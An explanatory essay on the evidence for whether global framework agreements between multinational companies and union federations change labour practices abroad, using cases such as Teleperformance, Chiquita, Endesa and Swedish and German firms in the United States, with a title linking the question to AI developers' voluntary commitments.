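# Do global framework agreements change what companies do abroad? The evidence, and what it implies for AI developers' voluntary commitments

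## What global framework agreements are and how their effect can be tested

A global framework agreement is a written agreement between a multinational company and a global union federation, in which the company promises to respect basic labour rights wherever it operates. Older texts call it an international framework agreement. A global union federation is a worldwide body of national unions from one group of industries. UNI covers services, and IndustriALL covers manufacturing, mining and energy. Companies sign voluntarily, and courts generally will not enforce the agreements. AI developers have recently made similar voluntary promises that are meant to apply across borders, so it is useful to know how nearly four decades of framework agreements have affected the conduct of the companies that signed them.

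### One agreement: Teleperformance

Teleperformance, a French company that runs call centres and moderates online content for other firms, had about 40,000 workers in Colombia when reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ) and TIME looked into conditions there in 2022. They found that some moderators watched videos of child abuse and suicide for as little as ten dollars a day, and witnesses said they had seen security staff harass union organisers near the Bogotá offices. In November Colombia's deputy labour minister opened an investigation, and Teleperformance's share price fell by a third in a day. In December the company signed a global framework agreement with UNI. The following April it signed a national deal that gave Colombian unions access to its workplaces, according to TBIJ's *Teleperformance signs ‘historic agreement’ allowing Colombian workers to unionise* (2023).

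The global agreement may be why the company let the unions in. UNI presented the April deal as the national implementation of the December one. But by then the company was also facing a government investigation, its share price had only just recovered, and it had carried out an internal audit of its Colombian business. Any of these might have been enough without the agreement.

Ireland provides a clearer test of the global agreement's effect. In April 2025 Teleperformance recognised the Communication Workers Union (CWU) as the representative of its Irish staff, all of whom work from home, although Irish law does not oblige employers to recognise unions. The company promised access and neutrality, meaning it would not interfere when workers considered joining. Bargaining starts only once 40 per cent of employees are members. CWU's *Global agreement in action* (2025) credits the global agreement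 and mentions no scandal or ministry involvement, though CWU and UNI both have an interest in presenting it that way.

The deal in Ireland also came more than two years after the global text. That text formally covered all 440,000 employees at once, but the parties began with Colombia, Poland, Jamaica, El Salvador and Romania, as Reuters' *France's Teleperformance signs agreement with union on workers' rights* reported at the signing. Those five countries held about 20 per cent of the workforce, according to the trade publication Nearshore Americas. The agreement is also not permanent. In October 2026 members of the Canadian union Unifor joined a worldwide day of action to back UNI's position on renewing it with the company, which now calls itself TP (Unifor, 2026).

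### Parties, contents and legal standing

Global framework agreements have two defining features, according to a chapter by Thomas Haipeter, Markus Helfen and Sophie Rosenbohm in *Industrial Relations and Due Diligence* (2025), a book from the training centre of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO). A multinational company and a global union federation negotiate the agreement, and it applies to the company's operations, in some cases including its suppliers. The company can give orders to its foreign subsidiaries because it owns them, but it can only ask suppliers to comply or threaten to buy elsewhere.

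Almost all the agreements rest on the core labour standards, the basic rights in the ILO's 1998 declaration. They include the freedom to form unions and bargain collectively, and bans on forced labour, child labour and discrimination. According to Telljohann, da Costa and colleagues in *The impact of European and International Framework Agreements*, the federations drew up a model agreement in 1998 and decided not to sign any text that fails to recognise these standards. Several agreements add minimum terms on wages, working time or safety. The agreements also contain what researchers call procedural norms, which are clauses on who monitors the agreement, how complaints are passed on, and who meets when.

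People often confuse global framework agreements with corporate codes of conduct, which a company writes itself and can rewrite without consulting anyone. Nestlé, for example, adopted business principles in 1998 that affirm employees' right to join legally recognised unions, while refusing to sign a framework agreement with the IUF, the federation for food workers. Gallin (2008), in *International Framework Agreements*, describes unions in conflict with local Nestlé managers in all parts of the world in the years that followed, sometimes over union rights themselves. Gallin was the IUF's general secretary for almost three decades and is not a neutral source on Nestlé, but the legal difference between a code and an agreement does not depend on his account. Under a framework agreement, unlike a code, the union is a party and usually has some claim to information, meetings and an answer when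 it objects.

Unlike a framework agreement, an ordinary collective agreement typically fixes pay and hours for a particular group of workers, and in most countries national law gives it a definite legal status. No international law gives framework agreements such a status. Gallin concludes that their strength depends even more than usual on the balance of power between the parties on the day they sign. According to Haipeter and colleagues, neither courts nor strikes can enforce these agreements. In IndustriALL's *When local struggles go global*, its general secretary, Atle Høie, calls one a "cross-border contract", which describes what unions would like it to be.

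Telljohann and colleagues note, however, that an agreement can be legally binding if national unions also sign it, or if the parties repeat it in a series of identical national agreements. Teleperformance's Colombian deal is a step in that direction. The Bangladesh Accord, a factory safety agreement in the garment industry, goes much further by letting unions take brands to binding arbitration.

### From Philips to Danone, and since

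The federations originally wanted something stronger. In the 1960s the chemical, metal and food workers' federations borrowed an idea from American unions, which had begun to coordinate their demands when several of them faced the same company. In 1964 the IUF's congress told its executive to win recognition as an international negotiating body. British-American Tobacco, the first company it approached, was not interested. The metalworkers got further with Philips, the Dutch electronics firm. In three meetings between 1967 and 1970, Philips agreed to warn unions before it moved important production to another country, and to guarantee workers made redundant by such a move at least six months' full wages. In the longer term, the unions wanted an international collective agreement that would include wages and hours. Philips grew hesitant, and the fourth meeting, planned for 1971, never took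 place. According to Gallin, companies typically talked until they realised that the federations expected binding commitments and real changes in practice.

The IUF and the French food company BSN, later renamed Danone, reached the first agreement, titled "Common Viewpoint", on 23 August 1988. In this modest document, they agreed to promote coordinated initiatives on skills training, on economic and social information for staff at every site, on equality between men and women, and on trade union rights as defined in three ILO conventions. More specific agreements followed from 1989, but accounts of their geographic scope differ. Gallin says the parties meant every one of them to cover Danone's operations worldwide, whereas Telljohann and colleagues say the five signed between 1989 and 1997 applied only to Europe until 2006.

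The number of global framework agreements grew after 2000. Telljohann and colleagues counted 66 by June 2008, half of them with German and French companies. Danone accounted for a third of the French agreements. The only US-based company to have signed one was the banana producer Chiquita, and its agreement covered only Latin America. By the end of 2020, 132 agreements were in force at 104 companies, most with headquarters in Europe, according to a count that Haipeter and colleagues cite. The number of agreements had doubled in about twelve years, but those 104 companies were a tiny share of the world's tens of thousands of multinationals.

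That is still the best figure for agreements in force. Global Deal's *Operationalising human rights due diligence through global framework agreements* gives only "more than 100" companies, and the US Department of Labor's *Example in Action* attributes over 50 agreements to UNI alone. Much larger totals also circulate, mostly because they include agreements that cover only Europe. The joint database of the European Commission and the ILO holds both kinds. Telljohann and colleagues found 75 European agreements alongside their 66 global ones, and the European agreements tend to deal with restructuring more than with basic rights. The ILO keeps adding to its repository, and its *Transnational Company Agreements in 2025 focused on fundamental rights, safety at work* announced the latest batch, some with new clauses on artificial intelligence, but gave no total.

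### Four links between a promise and a changed workplace

An agreement constrains a company if the company behaves differently than it would have without the agreement. Compliance is not enough to show this, because the company may have promised only what it was already doing. Improvement is not enough either, as the Colombian case showed.

Suppose a plant manager abroad sacks workers for trying to form a union. The agreement can put that right only if local managers know of it, someone reports the breach to people who can raise it at headquarters, headquarters acts, and the plant's conduct changes and stays changed.

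The clothing company H&M Group signed an agreement with IndustriALL in 2015. It says it trains suppliers on the agreement every year, and did so at 326 factories in 2025, which suggests that announcing it once is not enough. Reporting violations also depends on a local union that knows about the agreement and dares to use it.

Headquarters may also decline to act, or its intervention may not last, as two episodes from before the first agreement show. In June 1972 Nestlé's management assured the IUF that it attached importance to union rights in its subsidiaries. The next year it refused to intervene in a dispute at its subsidiary in Peru. The strikers still won, after dairy workers in New Zealand threatened to shut a plant that supplied Nestlé's operations along the South American Pacific coast. In Guatemala, an international campaign in 1980 forced Coca-Cola to buy a bottling plant and recognise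 its union. Four years later the directors whom Coca-Cola had put in charge made off with the cash and declared the plant bankrupt. It reopened only after a second campaign and a year-long occupation by the workers.

An invented example shows how the links combine. Out of 100 breaches, 80 happen at sites where managers know the agreement, and the agreement has no effect on the other 20. Someone reports 70 per cent of the 80, or 56. Headquarters acts on three quarters of those, or 42, and the change lasts in 70 per cent of these cases. The agreement has then corrected about 29 breaches, although no step failed more than 30 per cent of the time. If ten of the 29 would have ended anyway, because of a local strike or a labour inspector, the agreement's own effect is 19.

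If reporting falls to 20 per cent and the other steps stay the same, the number of breaches corrected drops to about 8 in 100. Better training and a more determined headquarters would not help much, because even if every other step worked perfectly, the agreement would correct only 20. We can therefore learn little about an agreement's overall effect from one part that works well, such as an energetic human resources department in Stockholm or Munich.

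The arithmetic leaves out violations that an agreement prevents. A manager who knows that headquarters will hear about a sacking may never sack anyone, so no complaint arises. But an agreement that nobody has heard of produces no complaints either. At ISS, a Danish cleaning and catering company, UNI left the review of compliance entirely to management, and researchers cited by Haipeter and colleagues found that no violations had been reported. That could mean perfect compliance, but it seems much more likely that the reporting did not work.

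### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest research to do is on the texts. Scholars collect the agreements and code which ILO conventions they refer to, whether they cover suppliers, and what complaint procedures they set up. One such analysis found that regular meetings were the only means of monitoring in around 41 per cent of the texts, and those agreements probably catch few breaches in distant plants. The texts mostly set an upper limit on what to expect, because a good clause may go unused, though a vague one may work if the people involved trust each other.

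Interviews can show how agreements work in practice. Haipeter and colleagues studied twelve companies, ten of them German, through 81 interviews and the agreements themselves. They could trace how a complaint moved from a foreign site to headquarters and who dealt with it there, which the texts alone would not reveal. The study excluded agreements for which they could find no implementation. That was reasonable for comparing how different procedures work, but it means the twelve cases cannot tell us how often agreements are never implemented. Only 13 of the 81 interviews were with management, mostly human resources staff at headquarters, so the evidence on whether plant managers abroad know of the agreement comes largely from unions and head offices.

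The signatories also publish their own cases. IndustriALL describes a dispute at Siemens in India that had stalled for years until IndustriALL and the German union IG Metall raised it with global management. IndustriALL concedes that local managers sometimes ignore the agreements but insists that such cases are the exception. They may be, but a set of successes cannot show this without a record of the complaints that failed. IndustriALL also says that workers in India would have had no channel to headquarters without the agreement, but IG Metall had dealt with Siemens in Germany for decades and could presumably have raised the dispute anyway.

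Statistical studies are scarce. The obvious design is to compare changes at companies before and after signing with changes at similar companies that did not sign, using outcomes such as union membership or the number of sites with a collective agreement. This would directly address what would have happened without an agreement. However, it requires comparable figures for individual sites in many countries, which companies seldom publish, and the sample is small because only about a hundred companies in the world have signed. Recorded violations are a poor outcome measure because a well-run agreement should bring more of them to light.

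### Which companies sign

Even with excellent data, it would be hard to isolate the effect of an agreement by comparing signatories with other companies, because signatories are an unusual group. Danone had no quarrel with the IUF in 1988. Its founder, Antoine Riboud, told the federation that he wanted strong unions because he could not imagine running the company against its employees, and Gallin thinks he meant it. Anyone who compared Danone's later conduct with Nestlé's would credit the agreement with what may have been Riboud's doing. More generally, Telljohann and colleagues conclude that a range of conditions must be in place before a company signs, including its tradition of labour relations, management's attitude to unions and the unions' strength inside the firm. Under those conditions, one would expect decent treatment of workers even without an agreement.

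In some companies, existing institutions do more than the agreement to enforce labour standards abroad. At one that Haipeter and colleagues call "Metal", staff checked labour standards at foreign sites and followed up violations. The researchers attributed this to the company's social responsibility programme and an active German works council (the elected body that represents a firm's employees), and said the agreement played a marginal role.

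The bias can also make the agreements look less effective than they are. Teleperformance signed in the middle of a scandal, so it would look bad next to a competitor that wasn't in one. Comparing Teleperformance with its own past could make the agreement look too effective, because companies under investigation tend to clean up whether or not they sign anything. A better comparison would be a firm in equal trouble that refused to sign, but there are few of those.

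Comparisons inside a single company avoid part of this problem, because all its sites share the same directors and traditions. If conditions improve first in the countries where the parties start to apply the agreement, and later in the others, the agreement becomes a more plausible cause. Teleperformance's agreement, which started in five countries, could support such a comparison. But UNI and the company picked those countries as priorities, and Colombia was plainly included because of the trouble there, so the five were not a representative sample of the 88 countries in which the company operated.

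## Why companies sign and what the texts commit them to

Companies sign global framework agreements even though stronger unions tend to raise labour costs and many multinationals already have a code of conduct they can point to. Their reasons for signing suggest what they will do when the first complaint arrives.

*Why Do Multinational Companies Sign Transnational Company Agreements?* (Hadwiger 2014) identifies eight incentives for signing, based on the wording of agreements, company websites and earlier case studies. Hadwiger's later book, *Contracting International Employee Participation* (2018), sorts them into four groups: keeping disputes few and private, public relations, getting competitors to meet the same standards, and satisfying governments or heading off government action. He thinks companies usually sign for a mixture of these reasons. Much of the evidence comes from preambles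 and interviews with managers, who have an interest in making their reasons sound good.

### Good relations at home and a better view abroad

Home-country unions make companies more likely to sign, but they don't fully explain which ones do. Most signatories are European, and Norway and Sweden have many for the size of their economies. A company that must bargain with the same union for decades has reason not to refuse it, because the union may retaliate later. Niklas Egels-Zandén studied how one European multinational came to sign and concluded in 2009 that it wanted to keep its unions' trust. But Hadwiger notes that many European companies with strong unions have never signed, and that few Japanese companies have, despite cooperative labour relations.

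If companies sign for this reason, they should comply well wherever the home union is strong and willing to take up a foreign complaint. *Employment relations in global production networks* (Fichter, Helfen and Sydow, 2011) describes an automotive company with 270,000 employees that fits this prediction. Its works council proposed the agreement. Unions later reported a fairly high number of violations, and the parties settled all but one through the agreed procedure.

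Headquarters may also want the agreement because it helps them monitor their subsidiaries. *Global Framework Agreements and Trade Unions as Monitoring Agents in Transnational Corporations* (Bourguignon, Garaudel and Porcher, 2019) studied ten French multinationals and found that the central managers in charge of social responsibility hoped to use the union network for this. A union member in a distant plant can tell them things that the plant's manager would leave out. Such a headquarters would probably act much more readily against a local manager who breaks company policy than on a complaint about its own decisions, such as closing a plant or pressing a supplier to cut prices.

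### Reputation, campaigns and competitors

Hadwiger concluded that most companies do not sign for public relations. A company that signs to impress customers or investors ought to advertise the agreement, so he checked the websites of the 50 companies that had signed in the previous five years. Five displayed the agreement prominently, and ten more had a reference that a visitor could find. Another 16 had only issued a press release, and 19 had done none of these.

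That goes a little further than the evidence allows. Hadwiger graded the websites on his own subjective scale, and he concedes that companies may reach important investors in other ways. Some companies also sign with particular customers in mind. In 2002, for example, the building workers' federation promised to vouch for the Dutch construction firm Ballast Nedam to governments and major private clients. A company with that motive will probably keep the promises its clients can check and put less effort into the rest. Whatever a company's reason for not mentioning its agreement, its workers abroad are less likely to learn of it.

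A company's silence about its agreement makes more sense if it signed to end or prevent a union campaign. Of the 16 companies on Hadwiger's list that had signed with UNI, 11 had neither a web reference nor a press release. Fichter and colleagues describe UNI as a federation that mobilises its member unions to put public pressure on companies, and a company that gave in to such pressure would have little reason to publicise the agreement.

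The French catering company Sodexo made the exchange explicit in 2011, when the IUF agreed not to start or support boycotts, adverse publicity or similar campaigns against it while the two sides were discussing the dispute under the agreement. Hadwiger points out that such arrangements could weaken deterrence. Suppose a breach would save a company €1 million and public exposure would cost it €10 million. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, the expected cost is €2 million, and the breach does not pay. Now suppose the company signs, unions bring complaints to headquarters first, and the chance of exposure falls to 5 per cent. The expected cost of exposure is then €0.5 million. A 50 per cent chance of having to put the breach right for €0.6 million adds €0.3 million, so the total is €0.8 million and the breach pays. But the company now corrects half of its breaches, and it might have corrected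 few of them before. Hadwiger leaves open which effect is larger.

Campaigns can also produce stricter agreements than friendly relations with unions do. *International Framework Agreements and the Future of Collective Bargaining in Multinational Companies* (Bourque, 2008) analysed 42 agreements in force in January 2006. IKEA had signed after a campaign about child labour at its subcontractors, and Chiquita after one about union rights on banana plantations in Central America. Both accepted two joint meetings a year, when other companies usually had one, and inspections involving outside experts. How long a company honours such an agreement probably depends on whether the union could restart the campaign.

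Some signatories want their competitors to bear the same costs. The IUF promised Sodexo that it would seek similar agreements with other multinationals in Sodexo's sectors. A service company with more than 400,000 employees, one of the four that Fichter and colleagues studied, went further and agreed to pay a substantial sum into a jointly managed fund for organising workers. Such a company has a commercial reason to help unions grow, but only until its rivals meet the same standards.

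At a building-materials company in the same study, management cared mainly about reputation and risk. When reports of violations at its suppliers reached headquarters, it consistently replied that it was not responsible for legally separate firms. The contrast with the automotive company is consistent with the idea that motives predict compliance. But the automotive company also had a powerful works council, and the building-materials company relied far more on subcontractors, so four cases are too few to show how much of the difference the motives explain.

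### What companies promise about unions and suppliers

Companies differ in what they promise about the right to organise. Fichter and colleagues found that almost half of the 72 agreements that existed at the end of 2008 only referred to the two ILO conventions on the subject. In about 40 per cent, the company promised strict neutrality when unions tried to organise its workers, and in the remaining 12 per cent it promised active support.

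Commitments about suppliers are harder to interpret, and much depends on the verb. A company that must "inform" its suppliers can comply by sending a letter, and a union can at least check that it was sent. A promise to "encourage" suppliers to comply requires more, but it is unclear how a company would show that its encouragement was effective. A company that promises to "ensure" compliance is responsible for the result, so an abuse at a supplier could put the company itself in breach.

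Bourque found that 32 of the 42 agreements he studied commit the company to inform or encourage suppliers. He reports the stronger duty to ensure compliance in the agreements of Hochtief, Carrefour and Chiquita and in all 14 signed with the metalworkers' federation. He also lists one of those 14, Volkswagen's, among the agreements that only require the company to inform or encourage, so the exact number is uncertain. Even the stronger clauses usually cover only direct suppliers, and one company dropped an inquiry into abuses when it realised that the firm concerned was not a direct supplier.

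Researchers disagree about how many agreements threaten suppliers with any consequences. Fichter and colleagues found that 44 per cent either left suppliers out or provided only for voluntary measures such as workshops, while the other 56 per cent had something stronger. Telljohann and colleagues examined nearly the same set of agreements and found that 77 per cent left suppliers out or went no further than informing and encouraging them. The difference probably comes from how they classified the agreements. Fichter and colleagues count a promise to "consider" action as a weak sanction, but others might not count it as a sanction at all.

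The French chemical company Rhodia agreed to one of the firmer clauses on suppliers. According to FIDH, the International Federation for Human Rights, it provides for precise sanctions, including ending the contract, if a supplier violates the most important provisions, such as those on safety or human rights. The Swedish paper company SCA promised to end relations with any firm that failed to remedy a proven violation after warnings. The security company Securitas promised only to "consider" not doing business with such a firm.

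Under its agreement, the French electricity company EDF must drop a subcontractor over serious, uncorrected failures on legal requirements, health and safety, ethical treatment of customers or environmental protection. The list does not mention union rights, so a subcontractor that sacked organisers in a country where the law allowed it would apparently keep its contract.

A company may also be unable to carry out its threat, because its obligations to the federation are separate from its commercial contracts with suppliers. In an article in the ILO's *Decent work in global supply chains* (2015), Hadwiger therefore recommends writing the labour standards into those contracts, so that a violation becomes a valid reason to end them. The German wood-products company Pfleiderer agreed to do this "wherever possible".

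At the other extreme, the agreements signed by the hotel group Accor and the retailer Carrefour each fit on one page. They contain little more than a commitment to respect the basic ILO conventions and to work with the unions to make sure that subsidiaries do the same. Yet Bourque found that Carrefour's agreement is among those that include a duty to ensure that suppliers comply. Such a duty is of limited use if the parties have not agreed what happens when a supplier refuses.

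These texts are weak by the standards of *Towards a multi-organizational practice perspective on implementation* (Sayım, Fichter and colleagues, 2011), which counts a text as strong if it covers suppliers and provides for monitoring, sanctions and detailed procedures for resolving conflicts. The paper treats implementation as separate from the strength of the text, which seems right. Unions used Accor's single-page agreement to support organising campaigns in five countries, including Indonesia and the United States. Statoil, the Norwegian oil company, had promised only to inform or encourage its suppliers, but after the federation's general secretary intervened, a Texas refinery lost its contract for refusing to respect the agreement's principles.

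Nearly all these sanctions fall on suppliers. For the company that signs, the agreements usually provide only for an amicable settlement. Among Bourque's 42 companies, only Skanska, the Swedish builder, accepted an arbitration board. The federations' general secretaries told him that they regarded the texts as "gentlemen's agreements" and that their most effective sanction was a campaign to damage the company's image. A federation that promises not to campaign while talks continue, as the IUF did with Sodexo, suspends its main means of enforcement. It can campaign again if the company stops talking, but a company can keep talking for a long time without changing anything.

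### Why the wording stays general

Christina Niforou's 2012 article on these agreements is subtitled "Global rhetoric versus local realities". Part of the gap between rhetoric and reality comes from the negotiations. General wording makes an agreement easier to sign because each side can interpret it as it prefers, but it also makes the agreement harder to enforce because the company can insist on its own interpretation when someone complains.

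This happened at the building-materials company, where negotiations lasted about three years and the two sides disagreed over whether to cover suppliers. In the end the company promised to "seek to use" suppliers that recognised the agreement's principles, which left the disagreement unresolved. When the federations later reported violations at suppliers, management could point out that it had never accepted responsibility for suppliers.

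The companies' caution only partly explains why the agreements contain so many general declarations. A text that applies in 60 countries also has to fit 60 systems of labour law. Bourque adds that national unions do not want the global federations to take over wage bargaining, and he thinks such tensions within the labour movement also contribute.

Quick negotiations can still produce firm terms. At the automotive company, where management and employee representatives had cooperated for years, negotiations took much less time than at the building-materials company and produced firmer terms on suppliers. The parties later renegotiated those terms and added the responsible purchasing manager to the team that handles complaints. Vague wording does less harm if the parties revisit it. However, 27 of Bourque's 42 agreements had no end date, so nothing obliged the company to renegotiate. The chemical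 workers' federation usually insisted that agreements expire after two or three years.

### How the texts have changed

By 2007 the metalworkers' federation and UNI were asking for a second generation of agreements, with stronger implementation, procedures for resolving disputes and active help for unions that wanted to organise. In the ILO volume, Hadwiger compared the 54 agreements that companies signed or renewed between 2009 and May 2015 with the older ones that Telljohann and colleagues had examined.

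| Treatment of suppliers | 1989–2008 | 2009–May 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 31% | 19% |
| Company informs or encourages them | 46% | 44% |
| Company may end the contract | 14% | 26% |
| Agreement covers the entire supply chain | 9% | 11% |

The share of agreements that allow a company to end a supplier's contract almost doubled, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Hadwiger earlier described the older figure, 14 per cent, as the share of companies that would take measures to ensure compliance, which need not include ending a contract. The decline in agreements that leave out suppliers is easier to trust. In both periods, the most common commitment was to inform and encourage suppliers, and only six of the 54 newer agreements extended beyond direct suppliers.

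Since then, the language of due diligence has spread. Due diligence means that a company looks for human rights risks in its business and acts on them. *Global Framework Agreements* (Avelar Pereira, 2021) describes a new generation of agreements that are more numerous and differ in content. The French car maker PSA first signed an agreement in 2006 and renewed it in 2017. In the renewed version, PSA explained how it looks for human rights risks in its supply chain and agreed to make respect for human rights a determining factor in choosing suppliers. A supplier that falls short gets a warning and must draw up a plan of corrections. If the supplier does not comply, PSA can remove it from its list. PSA still declined legal responsibility for its suppliers.

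In March 2022 the Belgian chemical company Solvay and IndustriALL renewed their agreement and described it as part of the company's response to binding due diligence rules, according to Global Deal. Solvay agreed to set up a working group to analyse labour rights risks at its suppliers. IndustriALL's working group on framework agreements has suggested borrowing due diligence language from the ILO's guidelines for multinationals because employers' representatives have already accepted it there, the trade publication Just Style reported.

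Due diligence clauses let unions enforce actions rather than results. A company that promises to ensure good conditions at its suppliers is promising a result it cannot fully control. Solvay instead promised to form a group and carry out an analysis, and IndustriALL can easily check whether it did. But Solvay could do both and keep buying from the same suppliers on the same terms, unless the analysis also obliges it to act.

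## Effects inside the company's own foreign subsidiaries

A multinational appoints and can dismiss the managers of its foreign subsidiaries and approves their budgets, so any effect of a global framework agreement should be easiest to find there. Hadwiger's review of 25 case studies in the ILO volume found mixed results. Nineteen reported on subsidiaries, and some described thousands of workers joining unions, but managers and unions in the subsidiaries had often never heard of the agreement. In *Regulating Labor Relations in Global Production Networks*, Fichter, Helfen and Sydow (2011) found that companies in a large majority of the cases they studied were applying their agreements slowly or not at all.

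### From headquarters to the plant

Before the agreement can affect a foreign plant, headquarters has to turn it into an instruction to local managers. The managers then have to understand what it requires in practice, for example that freedom of association means letting an organiser talk to staff. When workers start a union, the managers have to follow the instruction even if doing so is against their interests. If they don't, headquarters has to find out and overrule them.

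Headquarters owns the subsidiary and can insist on compliance at each step, but it doesn't always have a strong reason to. Local managers have to meet cost and output targets, and a union that wins higher wages makes both harder to meet. Headquarters also sets those targets, so a manager who receives a copy of the agreement may reasonably guess that the targets matter more. Many companies also prefer not to interfere in their subsidiaries. *Translating European Labor Relations Practices to the United States* (Helfen, Schüßler and Stevis, 2016) summarises earlier research which found that European multinationals tend to adopt local habits in America, including avoiding unions.

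Local law gives managers a further reason to ignore the agreement. The United States has not ratified the ILO conventions on organising and bargaining, and its law lets employers campaign against a union and permanently replace strikers. It does not require them to do either, so a company that has promised to stay neutral can legally keep its promise. The problem is harder in China, where the law does not allow independent unions, so a local manager could not fully honour the agreement even if he wanted to.

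Companies sometimes treat these two situations as the same, and answer complaints by pointing out that they obeyed local law. Herrnstadt (2013), in *Corporate Social Responsibility, International Framework Agreements and Changing Corporate Behavior*, argues that an agreement that requires only compliance with local law is pointless, because the company already has to obey the law. Herrnstadt is an official of the Machinists (IAM), a North American union that was a party to one of the disputes he describes, but he is right on this point.

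### Spanish, American and French companies in Latin America

*International framework agreements and industrial relations governance* (Niforou, 2012) traces the agreements at two Spanish multinationals, the telephone company Telefónica and the electricity company Endesa, from negotiation to their application in subsidiaries in Central and South America. The main obstacle Niforou found was local law, which took precedence in practice because the agreements were so general. That made compliance hard to enforce, and in some cases impossible. Neither headquarters showed the will or the capacity to impose its agreement on the subsidiaries.

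According to an earlier paper by Niforou that Fichter and colleagues summarise, Telefónica did not pass its 2001 agreement with UNI on to all its subsidiaries, and the agreement's standards clashed with national law in Peru, Mexico, Puerto Rico and Ireland. Before the company signed, unions from Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru had set up a network and worked out the standards with the two main Spanish union confederations. But local managers had taken no part in drafting or monitoring the agreement, only some of the local unions had helped to write it, and the unions were rivals. Niforou thought this explained why so few people on the ground used it.

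The law was not always the real obstacle, since Teleperformance later recognised a union in Ireland under its own agreement with UNI.

At Endesa the unions had set up more of the structures that such an agreement needs. According to CCOO, one of the Spanish union confederations, each country where the company operated had a union representative on an international forum. CCOO's energy federation and Latin American unions also ran a network to find local representatives. An active home-country union was evidently not enough when headquarters was unwilling to press its subsidiaries.

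Endesa's agreement also shows that a promise about subsidiaries can depend on who owns the company. According to CCOO, it ran from 2002 to 2012, and Enel's own agreement replaced it after the Italian company took Endesa over. When EDF sold subsidiaries, it got the buyers to respect its agreement for another three years, but in many sales the workers probably lose their coverage.

Chiquita's 2001 agreement with the IUF had better results. According to Fichter and colleagues, Riisgaard's case study found that the agreement made room for union recognition in Honduras and Colombia, helped unions conclude several collective agreements, and improved relations with management generally. A later study in Hadwiger's review put the number of new union members in the two countries at up to 5,000.

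The banana unions already had a regional coordinating body, and they worked with non-governmental organisations on consumer campaigns to make Chiquita apply the agreement. The threat to Chiquita's brand may have mattered more than the agreement's text. Endesa had much less to fear from a boycott because it sold electricity, mostly to people who could not easily buy it elsewhere.

A campaign at a French service company in Colombia gives better evidence of what an agreement adds, because the company and the country stayed the same while the unions changed their approach. Researchers have withheld the company's name. Although it had signed an agreement with UNI, its Colombian workers failed at least three times to form a union, and each time the company dismissed the activists. Unions represent only about 5 per cent of Colombian workers, and Colombia has long been one of the most dangerous countries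 for union organisers.

Workers tried again in 2010, this time with help. UNI set up a fund for the campaign and used its contacts at headquarters to press the Colombian managers, who signed a national agreement recognising the right to organise. An Argentine union sent organisers, and a Colombian labour organisation trained the activists, who held 180 meetings and made 348 visits to the company's sites. More than a third of the workforce joined, and above that threshold Colombian law extends a collective agreement to all employees.

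The union and the company reached their first collective agreement in early 2012. By then high staff turnover had pushed membership back below a third, so the agreement covered only union members, and the company could set the terms for everyone else. But the union had a recognised representative in 57 of the 72 workplaces, at a company where organisers had previously lost their jobs.

When the company's Brazilian workers planned a demonstration about their own conditions, headquarters threatened to break off the talks on Colombia. UNI's officials persuaded the Brazilians to postpone the protest so that the talks could continue.

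Three campaigns failed under the same agreement, which shows that its text did little by itself. But the successful campaign differed from them in several ways, so nobody can say how well its organisers would have done with the same money and no agreement to cite.

UNI also credits its agreement with Carrefour, the French retailer, with better conditions and stronger unions in Colombia, Argentina, Korea, Romania and Turkey, according to UNI Europa's *UNI reinforces global agreement with Carrefour*. The company in the Colombian campaign is anonymous, so the two accounts may describe the same events, and counting them as separate successes would be a mistake. Carrefour's agreement was only a page long, but Eurofound's *New global workers' rights deals* reported that UNI valued the formal position it gave them to raise violations with the company. The two sides renewed the agreement in October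 2025.

### Swedish and German companies in the United States

Helfen and colleagues studied whether the home country makes a difference by comparing four companies that had signed agreements between 2000 and 2004 and had grown in the United States mostly by buying American firms. One Swedish and one German company worked in construction. The other Swedish company made paper products, and the other German company made rubber products. The researchers gave all four pseudonyms, conducted 41 interviews, and checked the interviewees' accounts against the records of the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that runs union elections. They could not get access to American managers at two of the companies.

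In Sweden, unions represent workers at every level from the shop floor to the company board, and 68 per cent of employees belonged to one in 2008. In Germany, where the figure was close to 20 per cent, unions bargain over pay, while works councils deal with matters such as dismissals and restructuring. A works council must by law consider the firm's interests as well as the employees', and its members need not belong to a union.

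In 2003, management at the Swedish paper company drafted a code of conduct, but the union refused to accept it unless the company also signed a framework agreement that would "close the door on union busting". The resulting agreement had a detailed complaints procedure. Relations with the American union had been hostile until then, but the two sides went on to negotiate a national agreement that committed the company to neutrality at several sites. The American union organised a plant in Arizona in 2007 and won a collective agreement at a site in New York in 2009. Its lead negotiator credited the framework agreement and the national one together.

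The Swedish builder's American managers were less willing, and headquarters had to step in repeatedly. In Florida, where a dispute had grown into a union campaign against the company, headquarters and the building workers' federation, BWI, brought the local unions and managers together for regular talks. In California, local managers refused to bargain because they wanted to change an existing agreement. The president of the Swedish union complained to central management, which sent a delegation. From 2012, the American unions and managers met every year and visited worksites together.

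The German rubber company's works council wanted a strong agreement, and its head, who had worked with American unions, asked for specific sanctions. Management chose to negotiate with the national union instead. After two years the parties settled on a much weaker text, because the union and the chemical workers' federation preferred that to no agreement. In America the company kept unions in plants that already had them but fought new ones. One manager said that the access the unions expected "doesn't really exist in the U.S." In 2008 American and Canadian unions, working with the federation, got the company to add a promise of neutrality. Five years later, managers at a plant in Ohio tried to defeat a union by asking the labour board to count the votes of summer interns, but the union won.

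At the German builder, the parties adapted BWI's standard text in informal talks at home and set up no formal complaints procedure. Labour representatives told the researchers that the best way to deal with a violation was to phone management. When BWI brought both builders together with American unions in 2006, the German company's American chief executive behaved as if he had never heard of the agreement until the global chief executive reminded him. After that, headquarters was much less willing than its Swedish counterpart to impose anything on its American business.

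The researchers concluded that an agreement supports union representation abroad more when home-country unions negotiate and apply it themselves than when they share the role with works councils. In Germany, management could choose to deal with either the unions or the works councils, and it chose whichever was more accommodating. German unions were also wary of involving the global federations, for fear of upsetting their delicate relations with management and the works councils. The Swedish unions, which had no rival works councils, wanted an agreement with more force than the company's own social policies and dealt directly with the American unions. They may also have worried that companies that got used to weaker practices in America would bring those practices home.

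The damage at the rubber company happened because management could go around the head of its works council. He was the most ambitious negotiator there, and the national union settled for less, so it would be too simple to blame works councils as such.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Both Swedish companies had globally integrated divisions, while the German ones were more decentralised, and a headquarters that already runs its foreign plants closely can more easily enforce a labour policy there. However, the German rubber company controlled its divisions tightly through investment and still did little to enforce the agreement in America. Four companies are also too few to settle the matter, and Helfen and colleagues do not claim that all Swedish or German companies behave like this. Volkswagen, for example, tried to bring its style of labour relations to Tennessee and met resistance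 from local politicians.

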